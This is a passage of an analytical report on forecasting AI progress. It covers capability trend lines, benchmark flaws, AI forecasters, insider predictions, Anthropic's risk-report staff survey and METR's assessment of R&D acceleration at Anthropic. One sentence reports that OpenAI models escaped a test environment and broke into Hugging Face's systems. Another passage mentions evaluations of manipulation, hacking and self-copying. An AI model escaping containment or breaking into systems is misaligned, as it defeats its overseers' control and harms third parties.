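Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizon, which it estimates began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Reasoning models probably caused both accelerations, although the index sped up about five months before OpenAI released the first one.

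A break in a trend is easy to find by accident. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a speed-up on simulated data that contained none, and it detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), is more convincing because it compares curves by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures, then checked each curve's predictions for the following six months.

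On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

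The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A forecaster should hesitate to apply the faster slope to work that is harder to grade.

METR's estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double depend heavily on the period measured. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months over the previous six years. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January of that year with a larger set of tasks. The long-run figure hardly changed, but the doubling times for more recent models were much shorter. The last two columns of the table show how much the time horizon would grow at each rate.

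| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | almost 300 times |

All three rates come from the same organisation and method, but the highest and lowest forecasts they give for two years ahead differ by a factor of more than twenty. The record so far favours the rates based on recent data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of one hour. With a doubling time of seven months, the best model a year later would have reached a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with a very wide range that started at 5 hours. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original paper had already found signs of a four-month doubling time in 2024.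 That rate would have given eight hours, well within the range.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a different set of tasks, the WeirdML problems, and finds a similar rate of growth, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. But its time horizons are much longer, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's roughly 4 minutes and 12 hours. Forecasters can apparently trust the rate of growth more than the level. Whether the next model will handle "a week of work" depends heavily on which tasks forecasters use to measure it.

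Some researchers doubt that the growth will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data better than an exponential one, and that the time horizon will soon level off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning models. The paper is right that the recent growth depended on a particular advance. However, it compares the curves on the same data they were fitted to, which is little evidence of how well they predict the future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can hugely change the predicted ceiling. There has been no sign of a plateau since the S-curve paper appeared in February 2026, and the best ECI score has risen from 154 in late 2025 to 162.

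It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the public models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The case for a second speed-up rests mainly on unreleased models at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's own index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but outsiders haven't seen the scores and so can't fit a trend to them.

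### How accurate the forecasts have been

An earlier version of the method used computing power instead of dates. In its March 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A company can do this because it knows exactly how it trained each of its models, whereas outsiders have to compare models built in different ways. David Owen tried this in 2024 with BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks, which planners often want to know.

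Ho and colleagues tested their straight line by fitting it only to models released before September 2024. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, which made it the hardest time to forecast by extending the trend. The line still fell only slightly below the best scores of the following year. The error from a change in slope grows over time, so it is limited in a one-year forecast and much larger in a longer one.

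Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of three benchmarks about a year ahead. They first compared six methods on past results from 38 models. The two best methods predicted a measure of general capability from a model's release date, then predicted its benchmark score from that measure. For the published forecasts, they measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, because nearly every leading model has a rating there. In the comparison, the method using these ratings was off by about 9.5 percentage points, although some of the tests looked only two months ahead.

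The results can be set beside those of AI Digest's survey, which asked people about the same three benchmarks at nearly the same time.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

(The SWE-bench Verified result is Claude Opus 4.5's, as reported in ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*.)

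The trend predicted scores on software and hacking problems as well as the 421 respondents did, but it did much worse on machine learning research. It was at a disadvantage on RE-Bench, the machine learning research benchmark, because the only available scores came from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method left out the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. Most of the survey's respondents answered after OpenAI had announced o3, so they could take it into account before it appeared in the data.

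Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best RE-Bench score would reach 1, roughly the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score reached 1 about a year before their central date. That was within the interval, but an interval of almost eight years is too wide to help someone writing a two-year plan.

In spring 2026, the more prominent experts on the LEAP panel saw a baseline of 1.5 hours for the 80% time horizon, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the horizon doubled every 196 days from the day the survey closed, the slowest of METR's three trends, it would reach 3.4 hours by 31 December, matching the experts' median. At the rate since 2023, it would reach 5.2 hours. Todd's October estimate was six hours. The experts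 may not have done this calculation, but the faster trends were already public when they made their forecasts.

The experts were similarly cautious in their mathematics forecasts. The best FrontierMath score was 19% in April 2025, and the median expert expected 31% by the end of that year and 55% by the end of 2027. These forecasts imply that the log-odds of the score would rise by about 0.9 a year through the end of 2025, then by 0.5 a year. If the experts had kept the 2025 pace, they would have forecast 74% for the end of 2027. That would still have been too low, since a model had scored 94% by September 2026, but the error would have been about half as large.

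These comparisons cover few questions, and some of the outcomes aren't final. But they agree with the 2022 tournament, where individual participants did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. For a benchmark with a couple of years of results, a planner should start from the recent trend and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

### Where extrapolation fails

Faulty tests can keep benchmark scores from reaching 100%, the ceiling that Pimpale and colleagues assumed for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had checked the problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

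That means at least 16% of all the problems were faulty, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. A model can do better if it was trained on the published solutions, which OpenAI also found. The trend forecast and the survey median were both above 84%, so a model not trained on the solutions could hardly have reached either. The faulty problems probably explain why scores stopped near 80%, which had puzzled Epoch AI.

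The curve is also hard to fit at its low end, because when every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data contain almost no information about where the steep part begins. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Forecasts based on those estimates would then be too low for the benchmarks that forecasters most want to know about.

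The same model can also score differently depending on the set-up used to test it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few basic tools, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best publicly known set-up, it solved 62.2%. That is an increase of 1.2 in log-odds, larger than the increase from 10% to 25%. If testers improve their set-up partway through a series, a line fitted to the scores will overstate the models' progress. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the set-up for its own tests in February 2026, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

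METR's change of tasks had a similar effect. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, almost entirely because of the new measurements. The new set is probably better, as METR believes, but people had timed only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR has also warned since May 2026 that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

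Many things planners care about have no benchmark. No series of scores led up to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters sometimes fill such gaps by assuming that test results carry over to ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared that assumption with data OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about their internal work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from index scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

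Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to the work, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. The exact ratio is uncertain because he also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. He also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is more worrying for the method because it casts doubt on the predicted growth rate as well as the level, though the finding covers only a few months at one company.

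### The August 2026 audit

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data couldn't support forecasts. He audited the data instead, using a sample of 62 models and results published up to 12 August 2026.

His first finding, on forecasts based on computing power, is that only seven of the 62 models had both a published estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, and no closed model from 2026 in the sample had an estimate. The downloadable models had compute estimates but no time horizons on METR's current tasks, though METR had measured a few of them, such as DeepSeek-V3, on its older tasks. A government worried about what downloadable models will do next year therefore has no up-to-date METR trend to extend.

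This does little harm to forecasts based on release dates, which are always public, but Costa's other findings apply to those forecasts too. Using the seven models that METR had tested on both sets of tasks, he estimated that each doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without correcting for this will find a speed-up that never happened. Seven models are too few to measure the correction precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take 23 to 31 models tested on both sets.

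He also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon work. He acknowledges that this share partly reflects how he chose the sample. But if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of these results will have the same bias, and the many points close to the trend line will make the trend look more certain than it is.

Forecasts by people can also depend on METR's measurements. When LEAP asks panelists about the 80% time horizon, it uses METR's number both as the baseline it shows them and to resolve the question. If METR changes its tasks between the forecast and the resolution, everyone's accuracy changes too. Experts who rely on METR's chart also add no independent evidence, so a planner shouldn't count agreement between the panel and the trend as two confirmations.

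Experts have an advantage on questions that don't involve measurement. They can judge whether a company is close to solving a famous problem, or what a new training method might make possible. Costa accepts that a survey can be useful for a decision even when respondents apply different criteria. Most of his practical advice suits both kinds of forecast. He says forecasters should name the exact benchmark version and the model's set-up, say how many independent sources they have, and fix in advance how they will grade the result. LEAP already does much of this in its question rules, and more thoroughly than most people who publish trend lines.

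### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are another cheap alternative, and they can answer questions that have no trend to extend. A typical system has a general model such as Claude or GPT search for information, consider the question from several angles and settle on a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes trying a system from the company FutureSearch. The system took five minutes and cost $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its answer was 7%, within the 5–10% given by a human superforecaster.

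The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares many AI forecasting systems with superforecasters. About half its questions are generated automatically from public data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. The others come from prediction sites and tend to be about single events. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system also scored better than the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction sites, the first time any AI had done so.

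Good Judgment had raised several objections a few months earlier, partly by quoting superforecasters on the LEAP panel. One objection was that the benchmark is full of questions about finance, sport and weather, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. The July result for prediction-site questions weakens this objection, because Good Judgment had cited those questions as the ones where humans were still far ahead.

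Another objection was that with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck. Luck could explain a single winner, but it is a less likely explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above superforecasters on the data questions by July. Several of those entries came from the same company, however, so their results may not be independent.

A stronger objection is that the human scores are old. The superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for how hard each set of questions is, but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that the test leaves out much of what its forecasters do, including working in teams, updating their forecasts and deciding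 which questions to ask.

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid relying on old scores. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's newer entry was 40th partway through the summer contest, so a single ranking is weak evidence of skill. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best humans and the best AI systems are too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere.

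None of these results shows how well AI systems forecast AI. The institute's July results group questions by source, not subject. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. But that question is about politics, it has no outcome yet, and he didn't believe the answers.

Matching superforecasters is only weak evidence that an AI system can forecast AI progress well, since superforecasters badly underestimated that progress in the 2022 tournament. An AI system that reasons as they do could easily repeat their mistake. It could also do better, because it can look up every recent score and fit the trend without tiring.

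A fair test of AI forecasters needs questions that are still open, because a system may have the answers to old ones in its training data or find them online. At $8 a question, LEAP could put each of its questions about AI to several systems on the day a survey opens, record the forecast from a fitted trend, and compare both with the experts' forecasts once the outcomes are known.

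## What people inside the AI companies expect

Staff at the AI companies can see the next model before anyone else, while trend lines and AI forecasting systems rely on public information. But staff have stronger reasons than other forecasters to slant their forecasts, because their employers sell the models and many of them own shares. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

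### Six dated predictions

Company leaders often talk about the future but rarely give a date that anyone can check. The table lists six predictions that include such a date.

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Did not happen |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve | Perhaps true at Anthropic, false in general |
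| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | May 2025 | Software agents doing real work by the end of 2025 | Happened |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights, in 2026 | Happened |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | Happened, according to OpenAI |

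Musk's prediction clearly failed. Two months before his deadline, Anthropic concluded that its newest model could not yet replace a junior researcher.

When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code, he did not limit the prediction to his own company. A month later, Google's chief executive said AI was writing well over 30% of his company's new code. In October 2025 Amodei said the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. That may be so, but it is a much narrower claim than his original one.

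The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much more work gets done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

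In a submission to the US government, Anthropic predicted powerful AI, meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work by themselves for days or weeks. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an article by the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance that this prediction would come true at about 6%. Redwood Research also complained that Anthropic had never stated a probability. Some of Anthropic's wording ("we expect") suggested more than 50%, while other wording ("could") might have meant 25%.

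The prediction's deadline is still a few months away. AI's recent results in mathematics at least match the level Anthropic described, but the company still reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Redwood Research's own expectations for early 2027 were too cautious in at least one respect. It expected AI to succeed by then more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day, but Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached that level on METR's tasks in February 2026, a year early.

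Douglas, who works on training methods at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that people would see much more conclusive evidence of working software agents by the end of 2025. That evidence came, but it also showed that reliability on long tasks was limited. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model, which Anthropic released that November, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it would fail about half the time on tasks that take an engineer about half a day. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

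Altman's prediction about new insights looked vague when he made it, and a minor result could have been enough to satisfy a generous judge. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 meets even a strict reading of the prediction. The head of Google DeepMind was also far closer than published researchers. His 18-month deadline for such a problem had passed about two months before OpenAI's solution.

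The research assistant forecast is harder to grade because OpenAI set the target, defined it and announced that it had met it. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level" assistant by September 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI defined this in September 2026 as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

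OpenAI published some data to support the claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every eight hours of human work. In June, the agents had put in less time than the humans. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Researchers clearly rely heavily on agents, but these figures measure effort, not results. The agents did a lot of work but rarely any high-level planning, which does fit most people's idea of an intern.

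Six predictions are too few to give a success rate, and famous predictions aren't typical. Still, the leaders did best when they predicted what their own researchers could build within about a year. Amodei and Musk did worse with claims about all the world's programmers or the whole of human intelligence, where an insider's knowledge of the next model helps much less.

### Staff and public at Anthropic

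A survey can show what a company's employees believe, including those who don't speak for the company. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults the same questions, using the polling company Morning Consult to survey the public. Anthropic published the results in October. NDTV describes them in *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, and TecnoAndroid does so in *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

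| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study as well as a qualified professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to carry out research by itself by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) |

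The two groups agreed about the present but disagreed about the next sixteen months. TecnoAndroid takes this as a sign that privileged access to models doesn't explain the disagreement, because access should also have changed people's view of the present.

That inference is hasty. Knowing about an unreleased model mostly helps someone judge how fast the models are improving. Anthropic finished training one such model in July, a month before the survey, and many staff must have heard how it compared with its predecessor. Employees asked what "AI" could do today may also have been thinking of public models.

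Access is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expect it to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030. Similar jobs and regular use therefore account for only about a quarter of the gap between the public's 28% and the staff's 75%. The rest could come from better information, but people who think AI will change everything are also more likely to apply to Anthropic and stay there, and the survey can't separate these causes.

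Some of the employees' answers were more extreme than any company leader's. The median employee expected that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Yet 95% of staff thought Anthropic would employ more people in a year. Both can be true if, at least for a while, the company finds more work to do as each task gets cheaper.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said one reason to publish the survey was that what happens inside the company may show what will happen elsewhere. He estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. That is how far ahead planners need to look. But Anthropic's employees have large budgets for AI tools and early access to new models, and most of them do work that suits AI unusually well. A hospital or a tax office may not be using AI in the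 spring of 2028 the way Anthropic does now.

Only the question about 2027 will have an answer soon. The public is moving towards the staff's view on the Nobel-level question. Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, and 44% expected such a discovery by 2030, up from 39% in the earlier poll.

### Sixteen employees and a safety decision

Anthropic also uses staff surveys to judge how dangerous a model is. One danger is that a model could automate AI research, making progress too fast for safeguards to keep up. Most of the company's tests for this were saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so in its February 2026 risk report it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Most importantly, it asked them to forecast whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

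Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but found that the survey could not support it.

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to tick the same box, although a 45% chance would be alarming. Staff could also infer the convenient answer from the wording. The title referred to "ASL 4", a level of capability at which stricter safeguards apply, and staff read in the opening that their answers would help rule it in or out. The label above the main question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

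Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher probability at first. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers. It later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. Even so, following up only on the higher answers could lower the result but not raise it.

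One of the five never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR criticised the company for counting a missing answer as a "no" and expected it to correct this.

METR accepted the conclusion mainly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months by then without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended that Anthropic follow standard survey practice by surveying more people, using neutral wording, either letting staff enter any percentage or adding an option such as "<1%", and reporting how long each person had used the model.

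### Feeling faster and being faster

One of METR's own experiments gave it another reason to distrust the survey. Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of five years on established open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces METR's summary.

The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR asked the programmers to forecast how AI would affect their working time and to estimate the effect afterwards, and it collected forecasts from outside experts. The table converts the results into the time a job would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

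| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

AI tools slowed the programmers in METR's study by 19%, but the programmers believed afterward that the tools had made them 20% faster. METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown, including the size of the projects and their high quality standards, and thought the study's design was unlikely to be the main reason for it.

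The outside experts, who were economists and machine learning specialists, were even further off than the programmers. They expected far too much of AI, whereas forecasters have usually expected too little of it on benchmarks. A model's high score on short, self-contained problems doesn't show how long an expert will spend checking and fixing its work in a project with a million lines of code.

The result comes from early 2025 and from only 16 programmers, who knew their projects very well. METR described a later study with newer models in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). According to the AI Futures Project, that study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR considered these figures too low because many of the people who gained most from AI no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without it.

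That problem will be difficult to fix because randomised trials require people to work without AI some of the time, and fewer will agree to that as the tools become more useful. Researchers are losing their best way of measuring the benefit just as it becomes large, and have to rely on asking people how much faster they feel they work.

Staff at Anthropic say AI makes them much more productive. Wunan, who didn't believe the figures, writes in *Wunan's Shortform* that the heaviest users estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 in one of the company's earlier system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had said about Claude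 Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR's trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such claims. A job that the programmers thought had taken 80 minutes took 119, about one and a half times as long. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor, their actual gain would still be about 8 times, rather than 12. An overestimate of that size can't explain the gap between the staff's figure and the much smaller speed-up in the company's models, which METR later put at about 2.

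Part of the explanation is that AI speeds up some parts of a person's work more than others. Suppose AI does half of a researcher's job 12 times faster and doesn't help with the other half. The whole job then takes 54% as long as before, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast, even if the improvement feels larger. Companies also have limited computing power for experiments, so having twice as many ideas doesn't let them test twice as many.

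Thomas Kwa of METR estimated productivity from the amount of code engineers produce instead of from people's impressions. In a July 2026 post listed among METR's *Notes*, he argued that if engineers really were adding eight times as much code a day, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That figure is much more believable than 12, but it depends on those assumptions and on the amount of code, which Anthropic itself regards as an imperfect measure.

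### Forecasts in safety frameworks

The large AI companies have all published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Safeguards such as better security take months to build, so a framework works only if the company can predict a capability before a model has it.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind set a warning level below the level of capability it considered dangerous. The company aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. The warning level has to be low enough that no model can go from below it to the dangerous level between two tests, so setting it requires an implicit forecast of how much models can improve in that time. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic explicitly asked staff for "informal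 forecasts" of how likely further training was to improve a model's results before the next full round of tests.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk reached by any of their existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and other forecasts, but the company has to explain its assumptions. Companies put the estimate in a framework that they send to the European regulator but don't have to publish in full. The Code could therefore produce the insider forecasts that planners want, but most planners won't see them.

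OpenAI published one such warning in June 2025, saying it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its framework, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with little training create a known biological threat. In July it released ChatGPT Agent and, as a precaution, treated it as having reached that level. The warning was right, but it came only a month before the release, when the company had probably already built the model.

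Google DeepMind sought longer-range predictions from professional forecasters outside the company. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on skills such as manipulating people, hacking computers and copying themselves to new machines. The models showed no strong dangerous capabilities. The forecasters then studied the tests and predicted when a future model would reach given scores. Their dates for strong results fell roughly between 2025 and 2029, depending on the skill.

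The hacking part of that forecast looks reasonable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the forecast is about scores on Google DeepMind's tests, so a real break-in can't show whether it is right.

This method has a clear advantage over a survey of employees because the forecasters had no job or shares at stake and could see exactly what the tests involved. They lacked what staff know about the next model, but that knowledge is less useful for forecasting several years ahead. A company that wants a forecast for the coming year would do better to ask both its own staff and hired forecasters the same question separately.

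### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. No outside group had been given such access to an AI company's research data before.

According to thezvi, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, documents about research that AI had done by itself, and records of computing power, training efficiency and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews and saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, so they were probably the company's next generation.

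METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment had a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times, because the statistical interval covers only noise in the scores and METR also had to consider whether the index measured the right things.

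*Over eight months of progress in two*, an article about Claude Mythos Preview, shows why the extra models mattered. When Anthropic released that model's results in April 2026, it calculated the speed-up on its index from several starting points. If the faster pace began with Opus 4.5, scores had gone from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, one model later, they had gone from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. There were too few data points to conclude much. Six months and several models later, the estimate had settled near the lower figure.

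A gain of 28.8 points a year would be larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's version of the index uses different tests, so the two scales may not match exactly.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, Infobae reports. On a simple reading, the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, and would have risen to about 1.2 times without AI's help. METR stressed that this split was uncertain, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

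AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described signs that it soon might.

The 12-fold figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The polls and the index both showed a speed-up, but a forecaster who had used the polls instead of the index would have overstated it sixfold.

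METR listed reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so it could overstate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. But METR also observed that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the summary.

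The main difficulty is that readers can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should. Anthropic's forecasts of the future model's scores are also useless to outsiders while they remain secret.

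Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would add to the danger. That is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but a less convincing one for withholding a forecast of a test score, which would give rivals little help in reaching that score.

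There are still good reasons to take the central estimate seriously. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free access to their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion went against its earlier view. METR also disclosed disagreements within the team, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

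Outsiders had mostly expected less. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. That was a fair reading of the public evidence at the time. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report.

METR found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these limits several times during the assessment and wasn't confident that it had them right. This finding gives planners a reason not to assume a slowdown in 2027, but it is too weak to support a forecast that the pace will double again.

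### A steadier trend at Google DeepMind

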